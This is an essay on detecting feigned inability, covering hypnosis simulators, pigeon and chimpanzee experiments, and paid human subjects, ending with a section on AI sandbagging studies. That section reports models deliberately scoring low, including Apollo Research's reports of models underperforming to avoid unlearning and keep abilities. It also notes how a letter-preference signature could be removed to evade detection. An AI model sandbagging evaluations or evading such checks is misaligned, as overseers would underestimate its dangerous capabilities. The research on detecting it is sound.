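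The method works only if the hypnotist doesn't know which subjects are faking. When people had to fake hypnosis in front of someone who knew, they smiled with embarrassment and asked if they were doing all right. But when Orne didn't know who was faking, he could pick out the pretenders no better than chance. He then watched people he knew to be faking in front of his colleagues and noticed about a dozen blatant mistakes, but this didn't help him when he went back to being the hypnotist.

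In 1963, Austin and colleagues objected that the hypnotised subjects and the pretenders differ in how easily they respond to hypnosis, and proposed using good hypnotic subjects as pretenders. Orne replied that such people might really enter hypnosis while trying to fake it. If they then behaved like the hypnotised group, nobody could tell whether they were pretending well or were actually hypnotised.

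### Numbness with and without hypnosis

In *Hypnotic Tactile Anesthesia*, Tataryn and Kihlstrom (2017) used Orne's design with ten good hypnotic subjects and nine pretenders. The experimenter suggested that a circle on each person's palm was numb, then touched it with a thin filament on about half the trials. After each trial, the person pressed one of six buttons, ranging from "very confident" that there had been no touch to "very confident" that there had been one.

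| | Hypnotised group, no suggestion | Hypnotised group, numbness | Pretenders, no suggestion | Pretenders, numbness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches reported | 76% | 24% | 68% | 17% |
| False alarms | 17% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Area under the curve | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The area under the curve, which measures how well the answers separate touches from non-touches, fell by 0.14 in both groups. The experimenter's guesses about who was pretending were no better than chance.

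There are two hypotheses about the hypnotised group. Either they felt less, or they felt as much as before and acted numb. The pretenders show how people behave when they act numb. Bayes' rule shows how the result should affect our confidence in each hypothesis:

P(felt less | answers) / P(acted | answers) = [P(answers | felt less) / P(answers | acted)] × [P(felt less) / P(acted)]

If the answers are equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought it 80% likely that the hypnotised people felt less should still think so, and a sceptic who thought it 20% likely has no reason to change his mind either.

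When people pretending to be hypnotised behave like people who are, Orne concludes only that unhypnotised people can behave this way and that the session gives them enough cues to know how. The match doesn't show that the hypnotised people were pretending. He notes that some sceptics took such matches as proof that hypnosis is pretence, while some believers concluded that the pretenders must have been hypnotised. Both groups assumed that people who behave alike must be in the same state.

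Tataryn and Kihlstrom still conclude that the suggestion really reduced sensitivity. They rely mainly on an earlier experiment with 40 students, in which the area fell from 0.84 to 0.68 in the ten most hypnotisable and stayed close to 0.9 in the ten least hypnotisable. But nobody had told the least hypnotisable students to pretend. When the experimenters asked similar people to pretend in the second experiment, their scores fell too. Those people may have added noise to their answers, like the listener who tossed a mental coin.

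A strict criterion may also have lowered the measured area. This is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, and a tester with only a few points on the curve may underestimate it. The cautious observer in the blindsight example had a d′ of 2.00 but reported only 16% of lights. His true area is 0.92, but joining his one pair of rates to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives 0.58. When Tataryn and Kihlstrom told people to say "yes" only if they were absolutely sure, the area was 0.57 in both groups. When guessing was encouraged, it rose to 0.62 in the hypnotised group and 0.64 among the pretenders. Tataryn and Kihlstrom suggest that unconscious perception helped people guess, but their measure of sensitivity may explain at least part of the rise.

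The groups did differ in a later interview with the experimenter who had given the pretenders their instructions. Eight of the ten hypnotised people described a real loss of feeling, compared with one of the nine pretenders. Seven pretenders said they had changed what they counted as a touch, but so did three of the hypnotised people, and a fourth reported both a loss of feeling and a changed definition. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the two groups had different experiences, but it still relies on the hypnotised people's honesty. The pretenders knew they could drop the act in this interview, whereas a hypnotised person who had been acting had no such agreement with the interviewer.

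### Deafness and brain recordings

Franz, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis*, looked for differences in the brain. They asked 48 people, each in four conditions, to press a button whenever they heard a rare high tone among more frequent lower ones.

| Condition | High tones detected |
|---|---|
| Sitting quietly | 92% |
| Watching a silent film | 83% |
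| Hypnotised, with the suggestion that earplugs blocked the sound | 48% |
| Pretending to be hypnotised and deaf | 29% |

The experimenters also measured the P300, a brain wave that some researchers use to detect hidden knowledge. It was smaller under hypnosis and during pretence than in the other conditions, but did not differ reliably between the two. This may be because its size depends partly on how relevant a sound is to the person's task. Someone pretending to be deaf does not need to treat the high tone as a signal to press the button.

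Easily hypnotised people rated the tones as quieter after hypnosis than after any other condition, including pretence. This fits a real change in what they heard. However, someone actually trying to deceive would also rate the tones as quiet, and the volunteers evidently stopped pretending when they gave their ratings.

Unlike in Orne's design, the same people took part in every condition. About half of them (54% of the easily hypnotised and 42% of the others) said they felt hypnotised while they were supposed to be pretending. Orne chose pretenders who were unresponsive to hypnosis to avoid this problem.

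### When pretenders behave differently

Pretenders do what they think a good hypnotic subject would do, so it is informative when hypnotised people behave differently. Orne describes an experiment in which people received a hypnotic suggestion to run their hands through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment" in the next 48 hours. A secretary tested this as they left and again when they returned the next day. The most hypnotisable people responded as readily to her as to the hypnotist. All the pretenders responded in front of the hypnotist, but none responded to the secretary on both days.

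The pretenders had good reason to look out for hidden tests, yet they seem not to have noticed this one. The hypnotised people probably didn't notice it either, so they are unlikely to have touched their hair to impress an experimenter.

The instruction to pretend can also cause differences. Orne found that pretenders more often say "I don't know" when a question is ambiguous, perhaps because they fear giving themselves away. *Hypnotic Modulation of Autonomic Nervous System (ANS) Activity* (2024) describes a study by Gruzelier and colleagues that used sweating to measure how quickly people got used to tones. They did so faster than normal under hypnosis and more slowly while pretending, which the effort of pretending might explain. An earlier study by Bauer and McCanne found no substantial differences in heart rate, sweating or breathing, but it compared only six hypnotised women with six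 pretenders.

Better performance under hypnosis would be stronger evidence. *Difficult Turned Easy* reports that highly suggestible people found a hard visual task easy when they hallucinated objects covering parts of a moving display. But the comparison has to be with people trying as hard as they can. Orne asked people to hold a kilogram weight at arm's length, first under hypnosis, with suggestions that they had superhuman strength and that a table was supporting their hand. They beat their best hypnotic performance when they were awake and motivated by money and appeals to their pride.

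### What volunteers reveal about real deceivers

If a volunteer fakes something successfully, whatever his motives, it can be faked with the knowledge, cues and time he had. If a student can pass as numb at the first attempt, a claimant with months to prepare probably can too.

Pretenders' failure is less informative than their success. If nine pretenders all fail, as many as 28% of people like them might still succeed, because at that rate nine failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Real deceivers may also differ from pretenders in an experiment. Orne gave his pretenders no training and instructed them just before the session, because those who had more time began to worry about looking foolish. They knew they were helping science and that nothing bad would happen if the hypnotist caught them. A claimant may practise for months and lose his income if he fails. This could make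 him more careful, or so nervous that he gives himself away. An experiment with volunteers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the detection rate in real cases.

Studies of volunteers also can't show how many people fake outside the laboratory. Orne thought that patients rarely fake hypnosis of their own accord, except when they have a lot to gain, as in some compensation cases. In Bayes' rule, the volunteers' behaviour helps to estimate P(answers | acted), but P(acted) has to be estimated from other evidence. Researchers still use volunteers because they know which ones are pretending, and they can rarely establish this about a patient or a suspect.

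## Pigeons and chimpanzees with a known motive

Experimenters can't ask an animal to be honest, so they give it a reason to show what it can tell apart. Usually they keep it hungry and control when it gets food. A rat soon learns to press a lever for food pellets. If the lever works only while a lamp is on, the rat comes to press much more in the light than in the dark. But if the lamp is too dim for the rat to see, it will press equally often whether the lamp is on or off, as Herrnstein explains in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. Unlike a claimant who may want the tester to underestimate his eyesight, the rat would gain nothing by hiding what it can see, and would lose food.

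### A light that follows the pigeon's pecks

In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Blough measured the faintest light a pigeon can see, and how this changes as its eyes get used to the dark. His procedure, described in *A Method for Obtaining Psychophysical Thresholds from the Pigeon* (1958), adapts a hearing test in which a person holds down a button for as long as they hear a tone. Holding the button makes the tone quieter and releasing it makes the tone louder, so the volume rises and falls around the faintest level the person can hear.

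Blough could not explain such a rule to a pigeon, so he built it into the rewards. The pigeon put its head through an opening to reach two keys and a feeder. Inside, it could see a patch of light, which was the only light in the chamber. Herrnstein describes what the keys did:

1. Each peck at key A dimmed the patch by 0.03 log units, or about 7%. Ten pecks halved its brightness.
2. Now and then, a peck at key A also closed a shutter, which made the patch completely dark.
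3. Each peck at key B brightened the patch by the same small step.
4. Pecks at key B sometimes produced food, but only while the shutter was closed.

A hungry pigeon therefore does best by pecking A while the patch looks lit and B when it looks dark. But a patch that is too faint to see looks just like one behind a closed shutter. As the pigeon pecks A, the patch fades until the pigeon can no longer see it and moves to B. The shutter is usually still open, so no food comes, and the pecks at B make the patch brighter until the pigeon sees it and goes back to A. The apparatus records the brightness, which hovers around the pigeon's threshold. If the pigeon gets distracted and stops pecking, the brightness stays the same.

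A pigeon gains nothing from false pecks. Pecking B while the light is visible never brings food, and pecking A in the dark wastes time in which pecking B might bring it. Alternating between the keys rarely works either, because the shutter and the food follow irregular schedules. Blough also added small penalties for wrong pecks and a delay for pigeons that switched keys too quickly.

Blough exposed three pigeons to a bright white light for one minute, then let them work the keys to trace how their threshold changed in the dark. He averaged four runs for each bird and each colour of the patch. In people, this threshold curve falls, levels off, then falls again. This happens because the eye's cone cells recover quickly after bright light, while the rods recover more slowly but can eventually detect much fainter light. The pigeons' curves showed the same two falls for short-wavelength light,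 but the second fall disappeared towards the red end of the spectrum, where rods respond poorly. The curves leave out the first few minutes because the pigeons' pecking was unstable then.

Blough also worked out how sensitive the birds were to each colour. The resulting curve had roughly the same shape as curves from people with no lens in the eye and from electrical recordings of pigeons' eyes. Only the shapes can be compared, because the researchers shifted the curves up or down to fit.

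### What the curve assumes

| Premise | What would happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| The pigeon is hungry | It would stop pecking, and the brightness would stay the same |
| It has learnt when to peck each key | It would peck without regard to the light, and the brightness would drift |
| It has no other cue to the shutter | It might peck A until it heard the shutter click, and the patch would fade far below the threshold |

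None of these failures would likely produce a curve that falls with time in the dark and has a kink for some colours but not for red. The curve is therefore evidence that the premises are at least roughly true.

The height of Blough's curve is less certain than its shape. A pigeon that moves to key B as soon as the patch looks rather dim will keep the light brighter than one that waits until it sees nothing. The two birds may see equally well but use different criteria. The curve therefore shows that a pigeon can see light at least as faint as the recorded level.

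Rewards affect the criterion too. Kinchla (1969) trained pigeons to peck one key after a signal of one duration and another key after a signal of a different duration. Their d′ fell as the durations became more alike. When Kinchla made food less likely, their performance changed much as people's does when the payoffs change. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes a similar task in which pigeons sorted shades of grey. An experimenter who rewards one answer more often should therefore expect more of that answer when the animal is unsure. Signal detection theory can correct for this bias, and *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold Are Independent of Decision Bias* (2024) applies it to the faintest flashes mice can see.

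### Rewards for the wrong cue

Food gives the animal a reason to find a rule that works, but it may not be the rule the experimenter has in mind. Herrnstein describes how a Harvard undergraduate named Michelsen dealt with this when he tested whether pigeons can smell. A pigeon put its head into a stream of air and pecked at two switches. The left switch was correct if the air carried an odour, and the right switch was correct if it didn't. The seventh correct peck brought food, and the fourth wrong peck ended the trial.

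The uneven numbers make random pecking a bad strategy. A pigeon that pecks at random gets seven right before four wrong only if at least seven of its first ten pecks would be right, which has a probability of

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 17%.

A pigeon that strictly alternates between the switches never gets any food. If both limits had been the same, random pecking would have produced food on half the trials, which Herrnstein notes is enough for most pigeons. To stop birds from always pecking the same switch, Michelsen presented the same air again after every failure, so a bird that stuck to the wrong switch would get no more food.

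The pigeons' accuracy levelled off at 85–90% of trials, not counting repeats. They did slightly better with irritating odours, probably because these also stung. They detected milder odours too. Someone who had tested only irritating ones could have mistaken a sense of touch for a sense of smell. Michelsen looked for other cues in the apparatus and found none.

The most famous leaked cue was given to Clever Hans, a Berlin horse, by the people who questioned him. In the early 1900s, Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, rewarded him with food. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but usually wrong when nobody present knew it. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly as Hans began to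 tap and straightened up when he reached the right number.

Hans had a known motive and could tell right from wrong numbers of taps, but he did it by watching people. A larger reward would not have revealed this; Pfungst had to use questioners who did not know the answer, an early example of *blind testing*. Blough's and Michelsen's machines removed the questioner altogether.

### When a hungry animal still fails

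If a well-fed pigeon pecks at random, the experimenter can't tell whether it is unable to see the light or doesn't want the food. The problem is worse when two species do the same task. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared how rats and fish learn to choose between two options when the experimenter keeps switching which one brings food. The rats adapted faster with each switch, and the fish did not. But perhaps the fish were less hungry or valued the food less.

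Bitterman argued that experimenters don't need to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, which nobody knows how to do. If too little hunger explains the failure, fish should improve at some level of hunger. The experimenter can keep different groups of fish at widely different levels and look for one that improves. If none does, hunger alone is a poor explanation. The same test works for the size of the reward or the time between trials. Bitterman called this *control by systematic variation*.

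The method makes a failure much more informative, but it can't cover every combination of conditions. Five levels each of hunger, reward size and delay already make 125 combinations, and experimenters usually vary one factor at a time. An animal might succeed only at a combination they never tried. Bitterman's group later did find improvement in goldfish under different training conditions.

Such cases led the British psychologist Euan Macphail to doubt nearly all claims that one species is more intelligent than another. In the 1980s, he proposed as a null hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intellect. When one species does worse on a test, the cause may be its senses, body or motivation. He thought anyone claiming a difference in intellect had to rule these out first.

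Critics replied that no experiment could refute Macphail if he could always suggest another factor, and that failing to prove a difference doesn't show there is none. Macphail's hypothesis becomes testable if its defenders must say which factor explains a failure and what change would remove it. If they make no such prediction, a failure that persists across a wide range of hunger and reward levels is reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence of inability.

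Motivation sometimes explains a failure. In a study by Kuhlmeier and Boysen, seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature object in a scale model, then searched the real enclosure for the full-sized object, which was hidden in the matching place. When Kuhlmeier and Boysen started rewarding only finds on the first attempt, six of the seven did better than chance, including four that had failed before. Earlier practice may have helped, but a wrong first guess now also meant no reward.

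Rivalry may also increase motivation. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* (2024) reports that chimpanzees generally do better in competitive tests than in cooperative ones. In one competitive test, they found food more often when the experimenter reached for the right container as if to grab it than when he pointed to it helpfully. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) points out that the competitive version also made them open a panel before choosing. The extra effort may have made them more careful, regardless of what they understood about the experimenter. Competition does not always help, either. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions for cooperators and competitors* (2017) reports that the apes did particularly well in a cooperative task.

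### Chimpanzees with a reason to mislead

In 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack published an experiment in which chimpanzees sometimes gained by misleading a person. A chimpanzee watched someone hide food in one of two containers, both out of its reach. A trainer then came in and searched the container that the chimpanzee seemed to indicate by pointing or facing toward it. A cooperative trainer dressed in green gave the chimpanzee any food he found, while a competitive trainer dressed in white kept it (Heyes, 2014, *Animal mindreading*). With the competitive trainer, the chimpanzee got the food only if it had indicated the empty container.

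Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see*, summarise how the four chimpanzees learned. The chimpanzees guided the cooperative trainer to the food from the start. They treated the competitor the same way in the first 24 trials, and took 60 to 120 trials to start treating the two differently. They gradually gave the competitor fewer clues, and after more than 200 trials two of them pointed him to the empty container.

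This misdirection shows that the chimpanzees knew where the food was. Suppose one of them sends the competitor to the empty container on 20 of 24 trials. If it didn't know where the food was, the probability of it doing this on 20 or more trials would be only about 0.08%. The same argument applies to a below-chance score on a test of feigned blindness.

Withholding clues is harder to interpret. A competitor without clues will find the food about half the time, just as he would if the chimpanzee didn't know where it was. But the same chimpanzee reliably shows the food to the cooperative trainer, so the experimenters know that it can keep track of the food's location. A tester who suspects a claimant of faking poor eyesight rarely has a comparison like this, because the claimant wants to hide his real eyesight from every tester.

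### Deceit or a learned rule

Heyes explains the misdirection differently. The chimpanzees may have learned that pointing to the full container brings a reward when the trainer wears green, and that pointing to the empty one brings a reward when he wears white. They could learn this without thinking about what the trainer believes. Michelsen's pigeons learned the same kind of rule, to peck left for an odour and right for clean air.

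This explanation weakens the evidence that the chimpanzees were deliberately misreporting. On Mitchell's scale, the behaviour could be learned deception rather than an attempt to create a false belief. The evidence that the chimpanzees knew where the food was is just as strong, because they would have to know that to follow the rule.

A third possibility, between these two, is that a chimpanzee wants the trainer to walk to the empty container but doesn't think about his beliefs at all. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1988) distinguishes an animal that follows a drill from one that acts to bring about a result. He says the best evidence against a drill is that the animal brings about the same result by many different movements, in response to many different clues. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees used at least two methods, withholding clues and pointing to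 the wrong container, but rewards could have taught them each method separately.

The slow learning fits a rule learned by trial and error, which *Detecting Animal Deception* suggests is the likely explanation whenever an animal takes a long time to adopt a deceptive act. Monkeys in similar experiments were even slower. Karg and colleagues report that capuchins needed 450 to 650 trials before they reliably treated the two trainers differently. However, the chimpanzees had spent 24 trials with a helpful trainer before they met a competitor, which may have made it harder for them to change their behaviour.

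A *transfer test* can show whether an animal has learned a narrow rule or has a more general understanding. The experimenter changes the cue the animal may have relied on and looks at its first responses, before rewards can teach it a new rule. Heyes describes a test from 1990 in which two chimpanzees had learned to trust a trainer who was in the room when someone hid the food, rather than one who was not. The experimenters then kept both trainers in the room but put a bag over one's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer who could see, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they probably learned the new cue during the test. Woodruff and Premack could have run a similar test by introducing a competitor in different clothes, whom the chimpanzees had only seen taking food from others.

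In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, the philosopher Marta Halina objects to dismissing evidence merely because another explanation also fits it. She argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have given a different result had the hypothesis been false. For example, if a bathroom scale shows only whole kilograms, an unchanged reading after a marathon fits the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but it is poor evidence for it because the scale would probably have given the same reading if he had lost 600 grams. Halina also wants sceptics to provide independent evidence for their alternatives, since otherwise they can invent a new rule after every successful experiment.

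Halina defends later experiments, in which chimpanzees had to work out what others could see. Woodruff and Premack's experiment fails her own standard as a test of deliberate deceit, because the rewards could have taught chimpanzees to misdirect the competitor even if they had no idea that he could hold a false belief. This explanation has plenty of independent support, since many animals learn such rules. But Halina is right that sceptics shouldn't be free to propose any rule they like, and Heyes agrees that many of the proposed rules rest on common sense rather than evidence.

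Karg and colleagues designed an experiment that gave chimpanzees less opportunity to learn the right response from rewards. They tested 24 at a sanctuary in Uganda, half with a competitor and half with a cooperator. Four trays held pieces of banana under covers that were half opaque and half transparent. The competitor took any banana she could see, while the cooperator gave it to the chimpanzee. For the first 12 trials, the chimpanzees could only watch. A keeper then gave or removed the hidden pieces so that both groups got the same amount. In the next 12 trials, the chimpanzees could slide the trays to hide or reveal the food.

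| | Competitor | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pieces kept hidden before she came over | 73.4% | 56.2% |
| Hidden pieces revealed while she stood there | 48.2% | 84.1% |
| Share of the banana the chimpanzee got | 29.2% | 91.7% |

The chimpanzees kept more food hidden when they expected the competitor, although they had never been rewarded for this in training. The difference was not yet significant on the first trial, and they did not cover up food that was already visible. Karg and colleagues concede that the chimpanzees could have learned simply to link visible food with a bad outcome. Even so, the result is better evidence of flexible concealment than pointing that emerges after 200 trials. A 2018 review, *In what sense are dogs special?*, still calls the experimental evidence for deception in chimpanzees weak, but accepts that they seem to hide food from rivals.

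The last two rows of the table also show that an animal can have a motive to keep food hidden, know where it is, and still uncover it. The chimpanzees had good reason to hide food from the competitor, but they still revealed almost half of what was hidden while she watched. Karg and colleagues found that the chimpanzees kept more food hidden partly by spending more time away from the trays. Perhaps they found it hard to leave a piece of banana covered when it was within reach.

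### Paying people and hiding the purpose

Testers can also pay people for each correct answer, but the effect depends on the task and the amount. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on financial incentives and found that the most common result was no change in average performance. Payment helped mainly when people could do better by trying harder. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 questions like those in IQ tests. All received a fixed fee, and some also received money for each correct answer.

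| Extra payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23 |
| 1 shekel | 35 |
| 3 shekels | 34 |

The smallest payment seems to have made students try less hard, and tripling the one-shekel payment brought no further improvement. A tester who pays too little could therefore mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability. Trying several amounts guards against this, much as Bitterman's method does by varying hunger.

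These students had nothing to gain by failing. Suppose a man who feigns blindness expects $50,000 in compensation, and he would lose it by doing well on a 100-trial test that pays for each correct answer. He can get about 50 right by guessing, so honest answers would earn him about 50 extra payments, and each would have to exceed $1,000 to make up for the lost compensation. At that rate, a claimant who really is blind would also earn about $50,000 by guessing. Blough could outweigh any other motive with a few grains of food because he controlled when the pigeon ate, but a clinician has no such control over a claimant's finances.

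Testers can instead hide the purpose of a test, so that the subject doesn't know which answer would help him. Hiding the purpose may matter little for volunteers. In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth hinted to participants in 11 standard economic tasks what the researchers expected them to do. They estimated that the hints typically moved answers by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

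People with a reason to mislead can make much better use of such information. The students in Orthey and colleagues' study did so when they read how the test worked before denying that they had searched an apartment. Hiding the purpose protects a test most when subjects don't realise they are being tested, as when the secretary said "experiment" to Orne's volunteers. A claimant at a medical examination expects to be tested, and his lawyer may already have told him what the examiner will look for.

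## Language models given a reason to score low

AI companies test new language models for dangerous skills, and usually take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the skill. OpenAI has a "High" threshold for models that can do AI research about as well as a capable mid-career engineer. Its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), a public report on that model's abilities and risks, uses test results to rule out that a model has crossed this threshold. One of the tests has 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the best of three models scored 5.8%. If a model failed such problems on purpose, OpenAI could badly underestimate its abilities.

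In *AI Sandbagging*, first released in 2024, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) define *sandbagging* as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. They point out that both a developer and the model itself may have a reason to make the model look weak. They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both could do this while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. In its own early work, Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed sandbagging as one of four kinds of sabotage to test for.

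These experiments show that a model can fail selectively when someone tells it to, but not that it would do so otherwise. They also don't show a deliberate misreport in the sense used here, because the researchers asked for the wrong answers and so weren't misled by them.

### Below-chance scores in small models

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test for feigned blindness on three small language models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Each model answered 500 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, and the study had 24,000 trials in total. Every question had ten options, labelled A to J, and the model had to reply with a single letter without writing out its reasoning.

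One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model. Guessing would get 10% right. To allow for the 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli used a strict binomial test, in which a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as below chance. Cacioli planned to pursue the method only if at least three of the 12 combinations scored that low, but the lowest score was 15.6%.

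| Model | Honest answers | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0–63.2% | 26.8–61.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4–57.6% | 15.6–41.8% | 10.8–34.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7–62.6% | 22.4–60.4% | 3.0–8.4% |

The ranges run from each model's worst subject to its best.

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. They gave the same letter as in the honest condition on 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. We can therefore learn little from their scores about whether the below-chance test would catch a model that was failing on purpose.

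When told to underperform, Llama changed about three quarters of its answers in physics and law. Across all subjects it shifted towards the middle options, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. But Llama still paid some attention to the content, since it got 41.8% right in psychology, and a model that ignored the questions would get only about 10%.

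The instruction to pick the least likely answer, by contrast, pushed seven of the eight scores from Qwen and Phi below 10%, all but Qwen's 12.0% in law. Cacioli writes that these low scores would pass the strict statistical test, but each rests on only about 167 questions, because the 500 questions were split among three instructions. With that many questions, a score of 3.0% passes because a guesser would score that low or lower only about once in 1,900 tests, but 5.4% fails because a guesser would do so about once in 40. Only four of the eight scores are low enough to pass. Over all four subjects, though, Qwen got about 38 of 668 questions right and Phi about 33, while a guesser would average about 67, so both models were almost certainly avoiding right answers.

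Cacioli concludes that these two models could avoid the right answer but did not when told to underperform. This makes sense because the instruction doesn't specify a method. A model can comply by answering carelessly or by favouring one answer letter, and neither produces a below-chance score.

With ten options, avoiding the right answer also takes less knowledge than finding it. A student who can't solve a physics problem may still notice that one of the ten answers is absurd. If he always picks such answers, he will score close to zero. With two options, ruling one out identifies the other, so a below-chance score shows that the subject could have done well. A below-chance score with ten options shows only that the subject can tell the right answer from some of the wrong ones.

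### A preference for one letter

Llama may have favored the letter E because of how the questions were written, perhaps with tempting wrong answers often placed in the middle of the list. To check this, Cacioli repeated the experiment with the same questions and models but changed the order of the options (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026). The options in each list moved down by one to nine places, and those at the bottom returned to the top.

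Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the options in their original order and 49.9% in the new order, although E now stood for a different answer to every question. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when the answer was A. When it answered honestly, moving the options barely changed its accuracy.

The preregistered test still gave an ambiguous result. Cacioli predicted that Llama would choose the same letter before and after the move on more than half of the questions, but it did so on 37.3%. On another 19.7%, it chose the same content at its new letter. Cacioli attributes this to the move changing which questions Llama answers with E, but not how many. The figures fit this explanation. Since E was right about a tenth of the time, Llama must have chosen E on about 47% of the questions where E was wrong, compared with 72% where E was right. In signal detection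 terms, the instruction seems to have given Llama a very lax criterion for E without removing all of its sensitivity to the right answer.

Cacioli suggests looking for such patterns by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, Llama's score fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform. This measure would have detected Llama's underperformance, which the below-chance test missed, but nobody knows how often other unusual instructions make an honest model favour a letter. Letter preferences also vary between experiments. Phi favoured J in the first experiment but not in the second.

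Both studies come from one independent researcher, who used small models and told them openly to fail. But Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, found an even stronger preference for one letter after training a model to score lower. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the answers of an even smaller one, then amplified the training's effect until the fine-tuned model's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 90% to 24%. At that point, 97% of its new errors were the letter D. The same procedure pushed two Llama models towards A. No ordinary model in their comparison gave any letter more than 30% of the time.

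Gan and colleagues also showed that much of the lost ability was still there. A model computes a number for each answer letter and picks the letter with the highest number. The researchers used half of the questions to estimate how much the training had changed each letter's number on average, then subtracted that amount on the other half. At one setting, this raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, compared with 89.4% before the training. On many questions that the model answered wrongly, its internal states still separated right answers from wrong ones. The subtraction also removes most of the preference for D, so a developer trying to hide a skill could use it to avoid detection by anyone counting how often the model picks each letter.

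### Stronger models that avoid the right answer

Some of the strongest recent models have scored below chance. Gan and colleagues gave 250 four-option questions to Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked the models to answer at a stated percentage of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
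| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

With four options, guessing usually scores about 25%, but the lowest average score it can give depends on the answer key. D was the rarest correct answer in this test, so a model that always answered D would score 23.7%, and any other rule that ignores the questions would score at least that much on average. Claude's 22.4% could easily be bad luck. A score of 1.2% is only three right answers out of 250, while a model that ignored the questions would average at least 59.

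Neither model produced the score the researchers asked for. Van der Weij and colleagues had reported that models can aim for particular scores, so the wording or the type of question may matter a lot. Gan and colleagues' results would make sense if each question came in a separate conversation, as is common in such tests. A model would then have to choose between a right and a wrong answer each time without a running total. Told to "Answer at 20%", it might answer every question wrong, like the students who thought that right answers would expose them.

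The two studies differed in their instructions and number of options as well as in model size, so size may not explain why the larger models avoided the right answer while the smaller ones favoured a letter. The wording of the instructions alone can have a large effect. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to imitate a weak model, it still got 97.6% right, but when they told it to answer as a beginner student, it got only 32.0%. Both methods would have missed this drop of 65 points, because the score was too high for the below-chance test and the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

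A score of 1.2% shows that Claude and Gemini identified the right answers and avoided them. Gan and colleagues call this a "certificate of answer avoidance" but say it doesn't prove intent. Both models had been asked to do badly, and complying is no more deceitful than pointing at a red card when asked for red.

### The same questions with and without a penalty

Researchers use an *incentive contrast* to test whether a model will fail on purpose without being told to. They ask it the same questions with and without information that a high score will have bad consequences for it. The model has the same knowledge of the subject either way, so if it scores much lower with the information, the information has probably changed how it answers.

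The gap has to be larger than luck would produce. Suppose that a model gets about 90% right on average and answers 100 questions in each condition. The difference between its two scores then has a standard deviation of about

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 4.2 percentage points,

if the errors in the two conditions are independent. A gap of less than about 8 points is therefore weak evidence. A model can also happen to do better under the penalty, which makes the gap negative.

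The usual penalty is *unlearning*, which is further training to remove a model's knowledge of some subject. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) put the threat in a file of notes from a fictional meeting of developers. According to the notes, a model that did too well at arithmetic would lose its knowledge of the subject and never leave the training environment. The researchers wrote the steps in which the model opened this file in advance, so that it always saw the notes, then gave it a mathematics problem. In the control condition's notes, the developers would not release a model that did too *badly*.

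Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, brought this kind of test to wide attention in 2024 with *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo Research later wrote that several models scored lower to avoid unlearning, even though the researchers had given them no goal. In 2025, it reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to keep its abilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

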